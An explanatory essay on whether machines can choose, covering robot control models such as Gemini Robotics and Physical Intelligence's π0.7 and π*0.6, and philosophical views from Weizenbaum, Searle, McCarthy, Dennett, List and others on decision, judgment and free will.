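The most capable general-purpose robots now combine several of these mechanisms. Their central component is usually a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words into motor commands. Developers start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

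*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which one model plans and another controls the robot's movements. For example, when told to pack a suitcase for a trip to London, the planning model, called the orchestrator, looks up the traveller's itinerary and the weather forecast, works out which clothes would be suitable, and issues instructions such as packing the rain jacket. The action model breaks each instruction into segments lasting a few seconds, and sometimes further into written notes such as "close the gripper", before it moves the arm. When the orchestrator detects that a step has succeeded, it issues the next instruction. Turning on the action model's written reasoning noticeably improved the robots' progress on tasks with several steps, so the reasoning text does affect the movements.

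If anything in this system chooses between the rain jacket and the linen shirt, it is the orchestrator, which does so by generating text. Its goal came from the traveller, the deciding fact from the forecast, and its knowledge that people like to stay dry from training.

The newer versions keep this division. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports tasks that last several minutes and involve "hundreds of decisions". In one demonstration, a humanoid robot walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it into a green bin on a bottom shelf. The planning model can also stop the robot if a person comes too close, and Google DeepMind tests whether the model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain. Stopping for people takes priority over the task, as avoiding obstacles did in Brooks's robot, but here a model has to recognise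 the person and call the stop function. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes the same two specialist roles in the current version, which dates from November 2026.

The company Physical Intelligence has published more about what happens between the instruction and the movement. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model with about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Most of them belong to a vision-and-language model, and 860 million to an "action expert" that produces the movements. Given a task such as cleaning the kitchen, the system works roughly as follows:

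1. A high-level model writes the next subtask, for example to open the fridge door. A person can do this instead, and the researchers coached the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer in this way.
2. In some set-ups, an image generator draws what the robot's cameras should show a moment later if things go well. It draws a new picture when the subtask changes or after four seconds.
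3. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it in five passes into a sequence of 50 motor commands. On most of the robots this is one second of movement.
4. A simple controller moves the joints to match. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a fresh sequence.

The action expert produces one movement from a random start, and a different start could have produced another. It doesn't generate several ways of gripping the fridge handle and score them.

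Even so, the robot does favour good movements over bad ones. Ai and colleagues trained the model on failures and clumsy attempts as well as good work. People scored the quality of the recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches that contained mistakes, and the model received these labels along with the images. When the robot works, its prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about the fastest 15% of recorded attempts reached. Its preference for doing the job well therefore comes partly from text that the developers include in every prompt. A version without the labels did worse on every task on which the researchers compared the two.

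Instructions can also override patterns in a robot's training data. In the training recordings, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. It followed this instruction much better than the company's earlier models, which tended to repeat what the recordings showed.

An earlier model from the same company shows reinforcement learning at work on a real robot. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, had people label each attempt at a task as a success or a failure. The robot loses one point for every time step and a large number of points for failing, so the best attempts are quick successes. A second model, called the value function, looks at the scene and predicts the points still to come. Suppose that halfway through folding a shirt it predicts 400 more steps, a value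 of −400. The robot makes 50 steps' worth of movement, and the prediction is now 320. The advantage of that movement, meaning how much better it turned out than expected, is

−50 + (−320) − (−400) = 30

which means that the movement saved 30 steps. (The company rescales the values, but the principle is the same.) If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the movement gets the label "Advantage: positive" in the training data, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". At work, the developers prompt the model for positive movements. By the company's own measurements, this training more than doubled the number of successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Some of the recordings from this training later went into π0.7, so the newer model inherited part of its ranking from the older one.

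People influence this ranking in two ways. When an expert takes over the controls to correct the robot, the correction counts as positive whatever the value function predicts, on the assumption that experts correct well. People also decide what counts as success. In one shirt-folding test, Amin and colleagues counted a shirt as folded only if the collar faced up, so a robot trained on those labels would come to favour collars facing up. To get collars facing down, they could have changed the labels and retrained it.

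## The view that machines decide but do not choose

Every machine described so far, from the thermostat to the robot that folds shirts, works by calculation. Some critics think machines therefore cannot choose. They grant that machines make decisions, often good ones, but hold that choosing is different and requires more than calculation. The best known of these critics is Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who wrote one of the first chatbots and disliked how people reacted to it.

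### Weizenbaum on judgment and calculation

The chatbot, ELIZA, dates from 1966 and imitated a psychotherapist. Berry (2023) explains in *The Limits of Computation* that the program scanned a sentence from left to right, looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords, and applied a rule attached to a keyword it had found. Weizenbaum ranked the keyword "everybody" above "I" because people who talk about everybody usually have somebody in mind, and the program could then ask who in particular they were thinking of. People confided in it anyway. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), some of Weizenbaum's colleagues asked to be alone with it, and psychiatrists began to suggest using such programs with patients.

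Weizenbaum answered them in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, the book's central distinction is between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computation, so somebody can program it. Choosing is the product of judgment, which includes emotions and other factors that have no number, and which can compare apples with oranges without scoring either. The cleaning robot's planner, by contrast, could compare a dirty room with a flat battery only after an engineer had expressed both in points.

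Weizenbaum had one argument about logic and another about knowledge. In the passage on logic, quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), he withholds the word "judgment" from computers because their decisions would be "nothing more than a determined calculation", with only one possible outcome. His second argument is that some human knowledge can't be fully written down in symbols. A person who comforts someone with a touch draws on knowledge that is partly in the hand, and people learn some things only because others have treated them as human beings. Weizenbaum therefore expected machine intelligence to remain "alien to genuine human problems and concerns", and he included computers "now or in the future", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum*.

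The argument about logic is weak. A language model that picks its words at random has more than one possible outcome, and may recommend flat A in one run and flat B in the next. Nobody would say that this randomness turns its calculation into judgment, so having a single outcome can't be why calculation falls short of judgment. And if physical causes determine what brains do, human judgment also has only one possible outcome.

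The argument about knowledge is stronger. A language model may have processed thousands of accounts of grief, but it has never lost anyone. A robot with a gripper might learn some of what people know through their hands, but better engineering would not give it a childhood among people who treated it as one of them. Still, Weizenbaum said that no other organism could face human problems in human terms either, and few people conclude that a dog cannot choose between its dinner and a walk. His argument is a good reason to think that a machine would not judge as a person does, but it doesn't rule out a machine that chooses in its own way. Weizenbaum himself was willing to regard a sufficiently advanced computer as "a kind of animal".

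Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, a sympathetic review of Weizenbaum's book, complains that Weizenbaum never explains what judgment is and says only what is wrong with calculation. Angus offers part of an answer by pointing out that, despite what a schoolteacher may say, you can add apples and oranges if you call them all pieces of fruit. No rule of arithmetic tells you whether to call them that, so somebody has to judge what matters before the adding can start.

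The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues in *Difficult Choices* that if choosing means getting as much as possible of a single value, a choice can be hard only because it is hard to calculate. Yet people agonise over choices in which their values clash, and calculating faster would not help them. Judgment could be whatever settles such a clash. The woman with the three flats needs it if light, quiet and a good kitchen cannot be measured on a single scale.

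This account is better, but it no longer clearly excludes every machine. A language model asked about the flats can write a paragraph about each and then name a flat, without first giving points to light and quiet. Its computation uses numbers, but they are scores for words, and nobody thinks a woman fails to use judgment just because the firing of her neurons can be counted.

Weizenbaum's distinction excludes some human decisions from choice, and he was happy with that. Berry's *The Limits of Computation* points out that he borrowed from Hannah Arendt's description of government policymakers who prided themselves on being rational and who "did not judge; they calculated". In his view, such people had merely decided, as a computer would. His final position was a moral one. He allowed that computers might reach correct verdicts in court or in psychiatry, but held that they should not be given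 the work because their grounds would be ones no human being should accept. This moral objection is compatible with the view that machines choose.

### Searle's gap

The philosopher John Searle looked for the difference in the experience of choosing. In *Rationality in Action* (2001), he observed that people do not normally feel their reasons forcing them to act. The woman may have all her reasons for flat A in front of her and still have to make up her mind. If she makes up her mind at noon, she still has to pick up the phone at six, and once she has begun the paperwork, she has to keep going. Searle called the break at each of these points a gap. Her reasons do not close the gap, so she has to close it herself, which is close to Holton's view of choice. Searle also thought that someone with several reasons for the same act makes one of them effective by acting on it.

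A conventional program seems to have no gap. Once the cleaning robot's planner has scored its plans, it returns the one with the best score. It cannot rate charging as the better plan and clean the study anyway, as a tired or stubborn person might. This matters to Searle because he thought that only something capable of irrationality can be rational. On his view, a computer whose program and hardware fix everything it does is neither rational nor irrational, except in the eyes of its users.

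Language models fit this picture less well. The model that wrote out reasons against flat A would still recommend it in about 38 of 100 runs. Its written reasons leave the outcome open, and a random number settles it. Searle would not have accepted this as a gap, because he denied that randomness is freedom. In his account, a conscious self closes the gap for a reason. But then openness alone does not separate people from machines, and the argument depends mainly on consciousness.

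The evidence that people have a gap comes mostly from how choosing feels. Searle took seriously the possibility that brain processes determine every choice and that the feeling of openness is an illusion, although he doubted that such an elaborate illusion would have evolved. If it is an illusion, a person has an experience that a program lacks, but she could no more act differently than the program could. (The philosopher Christian List, who defends free will in machines, thinks that an agent's options can be open even when its physical parts behave deterministically.) The face experiment by Johansson, Hall and their colleagues also poses a problem for Searle. Some participants who received the wrong photograph gave reasons on which they could not have acted. This suggests that people are unreliable at reporting which reason they acted on, though it doesn't show that they lacked a gap when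 they pointed at a face.

Searle's argument concerns programs, and he did not extend it to every possible machine. He regarded the brain as a biological machine and allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers could be conscious. He denied that running a program, however good, is ever enough. He also accepted that the argument excludes some human behaviour. On Searle's account, a heroin addict overcome by craving has no gap, and so does not choose the next dose the way he would choose a shirt.

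### Making a reason when the reasons run out

Danielle Swanepoel and Daniel Corks look for the difference in an unusual place, the moment when two options come out equal. The argument of Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent acts by making decisions, and it usually decides by working out which option has more reasons in its favour.
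2. Occasionally the reasons for two options come out equal.
3. If a lot depends on the result, the agent should not simply plump for one. It can go over the reasons again, but they may stay equal.
4. An agent can get out of the tie by taking some further consideration and making it a reason through an act of commitment.
5. The ability to do this is a hallmark of agency.
6. AI systems currently break ties by logic, by mathematics, by an arbitrary fixed rule or by a random number, and none of these creates a reason.
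7. So current AI systems lack one of the hallmarks of agency.

The fourth step comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. She imagines someone who could become either a philosopher or a trapeze artist and who, after weighing everything, finds the two careers tied. This person has a secret love of sequins. Until now it has not counted for anything, but she can decide to let it count, and then she has more reason to join the circus than she had before. Chang calls the result a voluntarist reason, as opposed to the given reasons that come from the facts or from one's desires. She thinks that people who do this are also making themselves into a particular kind of person, one who cares about sequins. (Chang has in mind options that are comparable although neither is better and they are not exactly equal, whereas Swanepoel and Corks write mostly of equal reasons.)

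Swanepoel and Corks describe ensembles of neural networks that classify by voting. Suppose ten networks classify a photograph, and five vote "dog" and five vote "cat". The system might answer "dog" if dogs were more common in the training data. It might compare the average confidence of each side, and answer "dog" if the dog voters averaged 0.81 and the cat voters 0.74. Or it might copy the label of the most similar training picture. If none of these methods breaks the tie, it can use the vote of the network with the lowest number in the code, which gives the same answer every time, or draw a random number, so that the answer may vary.

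This example is an odd test for choice. The animal in the photograph is either a dog or a cat, so a tie among the networks means that the evidence does not settle which it is, and the sensible response is to guess well. A person in the same position would not improve matters by committing herself to the answer "dog". The two careers differ because there is no such fact for the trapeze artist to discover.

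The comparison with hiring is fairer. Two candidates have similar backgrounds and fit the job equally well. A human manager goes over the details again and then decides that candidate A's membership of a debating club will be her reason. Swanepoel and Corks admit that this may look arbitrary to an observer, but they regard it as the manager exercising her agency to the full. They think that a voting ensemble may resemble her up to that point, since it too examines the matter from several angles and combines the results. But it cannot turn the debating club into a reason. (Candidate B might prefer the random number, which at least gives him an even chance.)

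A language model could do something that looks much like what the manager does. It might write that the candidates are evenly matched, but A has been in a debating club and the job involves persuading people, so A should get it. Once written, those words raise the score of "A", although the club made no difference before. If creating a reason just means giving weight to a consideration that had none, the model has created one. The four tie-breaking methods on the list don't include this, because Swanepoel and Corks were mainly discussing classifiers.

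Swanepoel and Corks could reply that the manager commits herself and the model does not. Her reason is now something she cares about, and she might be expected to stand by it when the next debater applies. A model that starts each conversation afresh will have forgotten the club, but developers can give a model memory. A deeper reply, which Swanepoel and Corks make near the end, is that the model has no self that could commit. They quote the philosopher Dieter Schönecker, who thinks that calling a computer's states feelings is like saying that a planet flies because it moves through space. On this view, without a self there is no wanting, and so no willing. If that is right, though, it rules out choice by machines without any discussion of ties. If it is wrong, the way classifiers break ties gives little reason to deny that machines can choose.

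Swanepoel and Corks claim only that current tie-breaking mechanisms do not create reasons, and they end by challenging AI researchers to build a system that does.

### Picking a can of soup

People break most ties between options without creating any reasons. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Ullmann-Margalit and the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser reserve "choosing" for selecting something for reasons. Someone who is strictly indifferent between the options and takes one anyway is picking. Their example is a supermarket shelf of identical cans of Campbell's soup. A shopper who takes a can has a reason to buy soup, and perhaps that brand, but no reason to take that can instead of the one beside it.

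Tossing a coin would not save the shopper from picking, because she would first have to pick which can is heads. She might avoid picking by creating a reason to prefer one can, but that would be a strange way to shop. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser think that picking is everywhere, especially in commercial societies, and that life in them would be much harder if people insisted on choosing. They also apply the idea to options that are not identical. A traveller could compare forty hotels and find reasons to prefer one, but it is rational to save the effort and pick a decent one. Picking can also be rational when a great deal is at stake. Someone who faces two closed doors, with a fortune behind one and ruin behind the other, has no reason to prefer either door and can only pick.

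A machine that breaks a tie with a random number is doing what a shopper does, so if this showed that the machine was not an agent, it would show the same of the shopper. Swanepoel and Corks can accept this for choices like soup, or chicken or fish on a flight, because they require created reasons only when the stakes are high. The two doors are a harder case for them. The stakes there are very high, but a person who made her liking for the left side her reason would be no better off than one who just opened a door.

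The doors are a case of ignorance, like the dog and the cat, and perhaps choosing a career is different. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit argues that standard decision theory fits mainly middle-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. Big decisions change the person who makes them, so she cannot simply consult her present preferences. A philosopher who becomes a trapeze artist, for example, may come to care about things that would have bored her before. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser also suggest briefly that picking may lie at the core of what people are. If so, a person's deepest commitments could rest on a pick she had no reason to make, and Chang's act of will would be hard to distinguish from a pick that the person later stood by.

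By this standard many human selections are not choices, and people don't seem worse off for it. The distinction also gives no grounds for saying that machines only pick. When the cleaning robot selects the plan that uses fewer resources, it does so because of a difference between the plans. Biologists have asked whether that difference is a reason *for the robot*.

### Having something at stake

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, in *Free Agents* (2023), traces choice back to the first living cells. A cell has to keep taking in energy and rebuilding itself, or it falls apart. Some things are therefore good or bad for it, regardless of any observer. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has, in a very thin sense, a reason to do so, because it needs food to survive. Over hundreds of millions of years, animals evolved nervous systems that let them represent their options, remember outcomes and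 plan ahead, but on Mitchell's account they still act for the sake of a self that has something to lose.

The cleaning robot has nothing to lose in this sense. It heads for the charger only because an engineer set a penalty for running out of battery. If the battery runs out, the robot stops, and it works as well as ever once somebody carries it back to the dock. Defenders of the biological argument conclude that the reasons for docking belong to the owner and the engineer, and that a thing with no reasons of its own cannot choose.

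The biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues go further in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024). A living thing is always surrounded by more features than it can attend to, and it has to work out which ones matter. They argue that an algorithm can start only after somebody has defined the problem and what counts as an input. Organisms define these things for themselves because they have to stay alive, and Jaeger and colleagues hold that no computation can replace this process. Angus similarly pointed out that arithmetic cannot establish that apples and oranges are worth counting together.

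Barnaby Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, gives a more mixed picture. He rates systems on eight dimensions of agency, using the example of a network that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. It scores well on pursuing a goal and on having parts that work together, but badly on reflecting about its goals and on embodiment, partly because it does nothing to maintain the physical conditions of its own existence. It is also inactive until someone uses it, and unlike an organism it cannot expand the kinds of action open to it. Crook finds its profile unlike that of a bacterium, a human being or an industrial robot. The ratings are his own rough estimates, but if agency has several dimensions, a system that scores low on self-maintenance may still have agency in other respects.

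Some of these deficits are specific to the example. A robot vacuum on a timer starts its rounds without anyone prompting it, and a robot could in principle find its own energy, replace its own worn parts and break down for good if it failed. Mitchell leaves room for artificial agents of roughly this kind to have reasons of their own. Jaeger and colleagues would deny that the robot had such reasons as long as a computer program ran it, although their argument would not exclude an artificial system that organised and maintained itself as a cell does. They therefore disagree about whether self-maintenance must extend to the material the system is made of, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle that.

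People also choose against their own survival. Hunger strikers refuse food, and kidney donors accept a risk for a stranger. Mitchell's supporters can accept that these are choices and say that creatures came to care about things because they had to stay alive, and that people have since learned to care about much else. But if survival explains only how caring began, and people can now care about other things, this leaves open whether caring could begin in another way. People don't select their evolved drives, just as a robot doesn't select its reward, so a robot can't be disqualified from choosing merely because its goals came from elsewhere.

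Or suppose the woman is looking at flats for a friend who is abroad. She will never live in any of them, and she cares about the light and the kitchen only because he does, but she still chooses. A defender of the biological argument will answer that she has a stake in the friendship, if not in the flat, and that a machine working for its owner has no stake in either. This is the biologists' strongest point, and it depends on whether anything can matter to a system that was never alive. Being alive is not enough for choice, since the bacterium has a stake in finding sugar and hardly anyone would say that it chooses to swim.

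## The view that a system chooses if preferences and options best explain what it does

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that a system has preferences and chooses among options if that is the best explanation of what it does, even if it isn't alive or conscious. For example, a person playing against a chess program assumes that it wants to win, looks at the moves open to it, and prepares for the one that would hurt her most. She seldom wonders whether anything matters to it. On this view, if her kind of explanation is the best one available, the program does choose its moves.

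### What a thermostat believes

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was willing to ascribe beliefs and wants even to very simple machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that such a description is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. For example, a customer might say of a machine that it knows he wants a reservation to Boston, and can give him one, but won't. A legitimate description need not be useful, but it is useful if it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine.

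McCarthy described a thermostat as capable of only three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. Its one goal is for the room to be OK. He said this partly to provoke, and he conceded that anyone can understand a thermostat without it. But when a fault in his own heating made the upstairs too hot, talk of believing and trying gave him a quick way to sort the possible causes. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. In fact, a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water and couldn't, because a valve was stuck.

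McCarthy argued that ascribing mental qualities such as beliefs to a program can be useful even to people who could in principle work out from its code what it will do, because simulating the program and its surroundings may be a billion times too slow, and people usually can't observe its exact state. A programmer looking for a bug may do better to ask first which false belief the program has, and then look for where the code stores it. McCarthy admitted that these reasons all depend on the limits of human knowledge. He also thought that ascribing mental qualities was perhaps never logically required, even for people.

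### Programs that consider their moves

McCarthy did not think that a machine with beliefs automatically has free will. McCarthy (2000) held that a car has none, a chess program has a minimal amount because it considers alternatives, and a human being has a lot. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) divides the process of choosing into two parts. The first works out the possible actions and what each would lead to, and the second decides which result is preferable and does the action that leads to it.

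His simplest example is "greedy John", who can take one action that leaves him with $2 million or another that leaves him with $1 million. John prefers more wealth to less, so he takes the first. Anyone who knows this can deduce what he will do, but John still has to consider both actions to do it.

By this standard, the cleaning robot that scored its plans by cost has simple free will, and the thermostat does not. A frog that flicks its tongue at a fly doesn't have it either, unless it first compares the results of catching that fly with those of catching another. McCarthy thought that much human action doesn't meet the standard either, because people practise a skill so that they can react without comparing consequences.

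The standard concerns how a program works as well as what it does. A program can play tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) by looking ahead at the result of each move. Because the game has few positions, a second program could play identically by looking up the right move for each position in a table written by the programmer. McCarthy credited the first program with free will and denied it to the second. By the same standard, a chess program that switches to a table when only five pieces are left could have free will in the middle of a game but not near the end.

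McCarthy also tried to say what it means that a deterministic machine *can* do something it won't do. His method is to cut the wire that carries a component's output, feed in other signals instead, and see what results they could produce. McCarthy gives an example with three components. The second is a counter that starts at 0 and never goes down. On the first step it adds the signal from component 1, plus twice the signal from component 3. Component 1 follows a fixed rule and sends a 2, while component 3 sends a 0:

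- what happens: 0 + 2 + 2 × 0 = 2
- with a 1 in place of component 1's signal: 0 + 1 + 2 × 0 = 1
- with any whole number *n* in place of component 3's signal: 0 + 2 + 2*n*, which is at least 2

So component 1 can set the counter to 1 but won't, and component 3 can't. This is a weak sense of "can", in which a thermostat can heat a room that is already at 25°C. McCarthy therefore distinguished what a system can achieve from what it knows it can achieve, and he thought useful robots would need a good deal of this knowledge. He was not trying to console people who find determinism distressing. He remarked that East Germany denied its citizens choices, not the kind of freedom that some people hope to get from quantum mechanics.

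### Why a useful pattern might be real

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that when it is convenient in the right way to describe a machine as having beliefs and preferences, this is a sign of something real. If such descriptions were only convenient, it would be odd to conclude from them that machines really choose. Dennett distinguished three ways to predict a chess program. One can follow the electricity through the chips, read the code and assume that it works as designed, or treat the program as an agent that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and so expect a good move. He called the third way the intentional stance. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes his definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way.

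In his essay *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compared this to finding a pattern in a picture. A row of 1,000 dots might alternate between ten black and ten white, with ten dots the wrong colour. Stating the rule and listing the ten exceptions is much shorter than listing all 1,000 dots, and the rule also gives a good guess about the next dots. If the dots were random, no shorter description would work. Dennett held that a pattern is real if such a shorter description exists, even if nobody has noticed the pattern or the description contains some errors.

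He also imagined Martians who could predict human beings atom by atom. They would correctly predict that the woman in the earlier example rings the letting agent at six. But if they didn't know that she wanted flat A, they would miss that she would have borrowed a phone or walked to the office had hers been dead. Very different movements of her body would have led to the same lease, and they have her preference in common.

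Many people still find Dennett's definition too generous, because it seems to make agency depend on the observer. List suggests a more realist reading, on which a good explanation is evidence of agency but does not define it, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself. This reading is easier to defend because it allows that a prediction can succeed for the wrong reason.

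### List's three conditions

List asks whether AI systems could have free will, by which he means an ordinary capacity to choose and to control what one does. To decide whether a defendant acted freely, a judge asks whether he was, say, sleepwalking, not whether he broke the laws of nature. List's definition has three conditions.

List's first condition is intentional agency, which means acting towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. On his thin definitions, a belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a target or ranks possible outcomes. Even a thermostat meets this condition in a rudimentary way, and a chess program meets it by representing the board and ranking positions. Suppose a user asks a language model with tools for reading and editing files to repair a program that fails a test. The model has a target, and it gets information about how things are from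 the error message. Critics reply that language models contradict themselves from one prompt to the next, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs. List answers that an accurate internal map of the world could help a model predict text, and that whether a given system has one is largely an empirical question.

The second condition is having alternative possibilities. The thermostat has two, the chess program usually has dozens, and the language model has as many as its tools allow. List thinks that anyone who explains an action by an agent's goals has already assumed alternatives, because they are explaining why the agent did one thing rather than another. For example, it makes no sense to ask why the self-driving car went through the junction rather than stopping if stopping was never an option.

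The test for the third condition, control, consists of two "what if" questions. A committee member raises his arm because he intends to vote yes. He would have kept it down without that intention, and he would still have raised it if he had had the same intention on a slightly different afternoon. The exact state of his neurons fails the first part of the test because, if that state had not occurred, a slightly different one would have, and his arm would still have gone up. List therefore says that the intention made the difference.

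The language model would pass if its file edits changed with its goal and with what it had read. If the error message had named a different file, it should have opened that one. If the user had asked only for an explanation of the fault, it should have left the files alone. The chess program does well too, because its moves would be very different if a programmer told it to lose as fast as possible. Even the thermostat's switching depends on its reading and its setting.

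All three systems thus seem to meet the conditions, at least minimally, which would make free will very common. List avoids this by adding that a system must be better explained as a choosing agent than in some other way. The thermostat fails because the rule "on below 19°C, off above 21°C" is simpler and explains everything it does. He thinks the chess program also fails, because one can describe it without mentioning choice, as a device whose rule takes each position to exactly one next position.

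The thermostat's rule can be written in one line, but the chess program's rule is too long for anyone to write out position by position. In practice, we can only say that the program makes whichever move scores best, and List concedes in a footnote that this description may reintroduce choice. He also allows that a system counts as choosing if it is so complex that other explanations are not practically feasible. A strong chess program seems to meet that condition, so McCarthy's verdict on it looks better than List's.

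The wording of the test matters for such cases. In the first version of his paper, List asked whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system as a choosing agent. By March 2025 he asked only for good explanatory reasons to view it that way. Under the first wording, a system would no longer count as choosing once someone found a workable mechanical explanation of it, however clumsy, while the later wording requires only that the explanation in terms of choice be better.

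List does not require a system to be conscious or to show initiative to count as choosing, and he treats consciousness as a separate question. He suggests that a language model that does nothing until somebody prompts it is like a hibernating animal, and can choose while it is active. To be morally responsible, a system would also need to understand moral matters.

### Alternatives on deterministic hardware

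A language model can run so that the same text always produces the same answer. It is not obvious how such a system could have alternatives. List argues that whether it has them depends on the level at which one describes the system.

Suppose the model that is repairing a program has read the error message, wants the test to pass, and thinks that the fault could be in file A or file B. That describes it as an agent. Many exact states of the computer fit this description, because small differences in the earlier text change the numbers inside the model. To keep things simple, say there are four:

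| Exact state of the computer | What the model does next |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | opens file A |
| 2 | opens file A |
| 3 | opens file B |
| 4 | opens file B |

The model's exact state allows only one outcome, but given only its preferences and beliefs, it could open either file. List holds that free will, in people as well as machines, concerns what is possible given preferences and beliefs. A free choice can also be predictable. List's friends know that he dislikes alcohol and can predict that he will order something else, but the order is still his choice.

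These options may seem to exist only because the description leaves out physical detail. A die in the air also has six possible results if one ignores its exact position and speed, but nobody thinks it chooses. List can reasonably reply that the die has no goals and so fails the first condition, but then the second condition excludes very little by itself. Searle, who thought that choosing requires a conscious self to close the gap between reasons and action, would say that an outcome can be open under a description without being open to the agent. List replies that human alternatives are of the same sort. If so, the objection applies to human freedom as much as to machines.

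### Agents built from language models

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies the three conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and a way to carry out plans. Such an agent sets itself goals, breaks them into steps and adjusts its tactics when something goes wrong. Martela is concerned with "functional" free will, which an entity has if observers must assume it to explain and predict the entity's behavior.

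According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined two agents and concluded that both meet all three conditions. Voyager plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik is a fictional drone. The Debrief quotes him as saying that we need to assume the latest agents have free will if we want to predict their behaviour. He expects his approach to apply broadly, although he examined only these two systems.

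Voyager supports the argument well. To predict whether it will next dig for iron or build a furnace, an observer needs to know what is in its inventory and what it is trying to make. Describing its program as a loop that proposes a task, writes code, runs it and reads the errors is correct, but it isn't enough for this prediction. The drone adds much less support because it doesn't exist, so nobody can check whether an assumption predicts its behaviour. It can only illustrate what the conditions mean.

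Even in Voyager's case, one might accept that it has goals without accepting that it has free will. An observer can predict that Voyager will build a furnace without considering whether it could have done otherwise. List would answer that the observer has already assumed alternatives, because "it built a furnace in order to smelt iron" means that it did this instead of something less useful. If he is right, Martela's conclusion follows from Voyager's having goals, and the evidence that it has free will is only as strong as the evidence that it has goals.

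It is harder to say what ordinary chatbots want, because they have no concrete task such as building a furnace. Interpretationism is the theory that a creature's attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, depend on patterns in its behaviour as a whole. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe the theory as requiring neither consciousness nor a particular inner state for each belief or desire. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have used it to ask what ChatGPT wants.

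An interpretationist can compare hypotheses about what ChatGPT wants. The hypothesis that it wants to produce likely text predicts hardly anything until someone specifies which text is likely, although its training did begin with prediction. The hypothesis that it wants to help the user predicts that it will answer a badly spelled question instead of continuing in the same spelling, and that it will explain a bridge differently to a child and an engineer. But it also predicts that ChatGPT will help with dangerous requests, which it often refuses, so the interpretationist adds a desire to avoid harm. Two desires are a simple way to explain thousands of conversations, but if every new conversation required another desire, the theory would soon be as complex as the transcripts.

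Goldstein also takes a mixed approach in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, written with Levinstein. They look at a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act, so they require more than good predictions of behaviour.

### The objection that ascription is cheap

Searle thought that McCarthy had made belief ridiculous. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's account of asking McCarthy what beliefs McCarthy's thermostat had. McCarthy listed three. Searle admired his courage, but told the story as his favourite example of exaggerated claims for computers.

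The joke points to a serious problem, which is that preferences can fit anything. Take a complete record of what some object did, give a utility of 1 to each thing it did and 0 to everything it might have done instead, and the object has maximised its utility perfectly. A stone on a beach turns out to have a strong preference for lying there. The same method can make even the preference cycle with the three flats disappear. An interpreter may treat "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as different options. Then there are six options, each appears in only one comparison, and numbers are easy to find:

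- u(A when offered B) = 1, u(B when offered A) = 0
- u(B when offered C) = 1, u(C when offered B) = 0
- u(C when offered A) = 1, u(A when offered C) = 0

If anything can have a utility function, then having one can't be what distinguishes a chooser from a stone.

Defenders of the view should accept the arithmetic. They reply that these functions are useless. The list of the stone's utilities is as long as the record of its behaviour, so it is not a pattern in Dennett's sense, and it doesn't predict what the stone will do tomorrow. The six numbers for the flats imply nothing about a fourth flat. An ascription counts as evidence of choice only if it predicts cases that nobody used to fit it, and predicts them better than a simpler mechanical description does. For the stone, the mechanical description "it stays where it is unless something pushes it" predicts better than the utilities do.

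McCarthy gave part of this reply in 1979. He preferred ascriptions with fewer beliefs, so that stones would get none, and he compared the interpreter to someone solving a cryptogram. A very short cryptogram may have several solutions, but a long one almost never has two that both make sense. A thermostat's behaviour is like a very short cryptogram, because many interpretations fit it. An agent that spends a day repairing software produces far more behaviour for an interpretation to explain, so fewer interpretations fit.

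### What would make an ascription fail

Suppose an agent has booked 100 flights and taken the cheapest every time, on a site that lists the cheapest flight first. A preference for cheap flights would explain all 100 bookings, but so would a simpler rule, "take the first result". Sorting the list by departure time would test which explanation is right. If the agent now takes the first flight whatever it costs, it was a mistake to attribute a preference for cheap flights to it. If it goes down the list to the cheapest, the simpler rule was wrong, and the next step is to check whether the agent still picks the cheapest flight when prices are in another currency or the request is worded differently.

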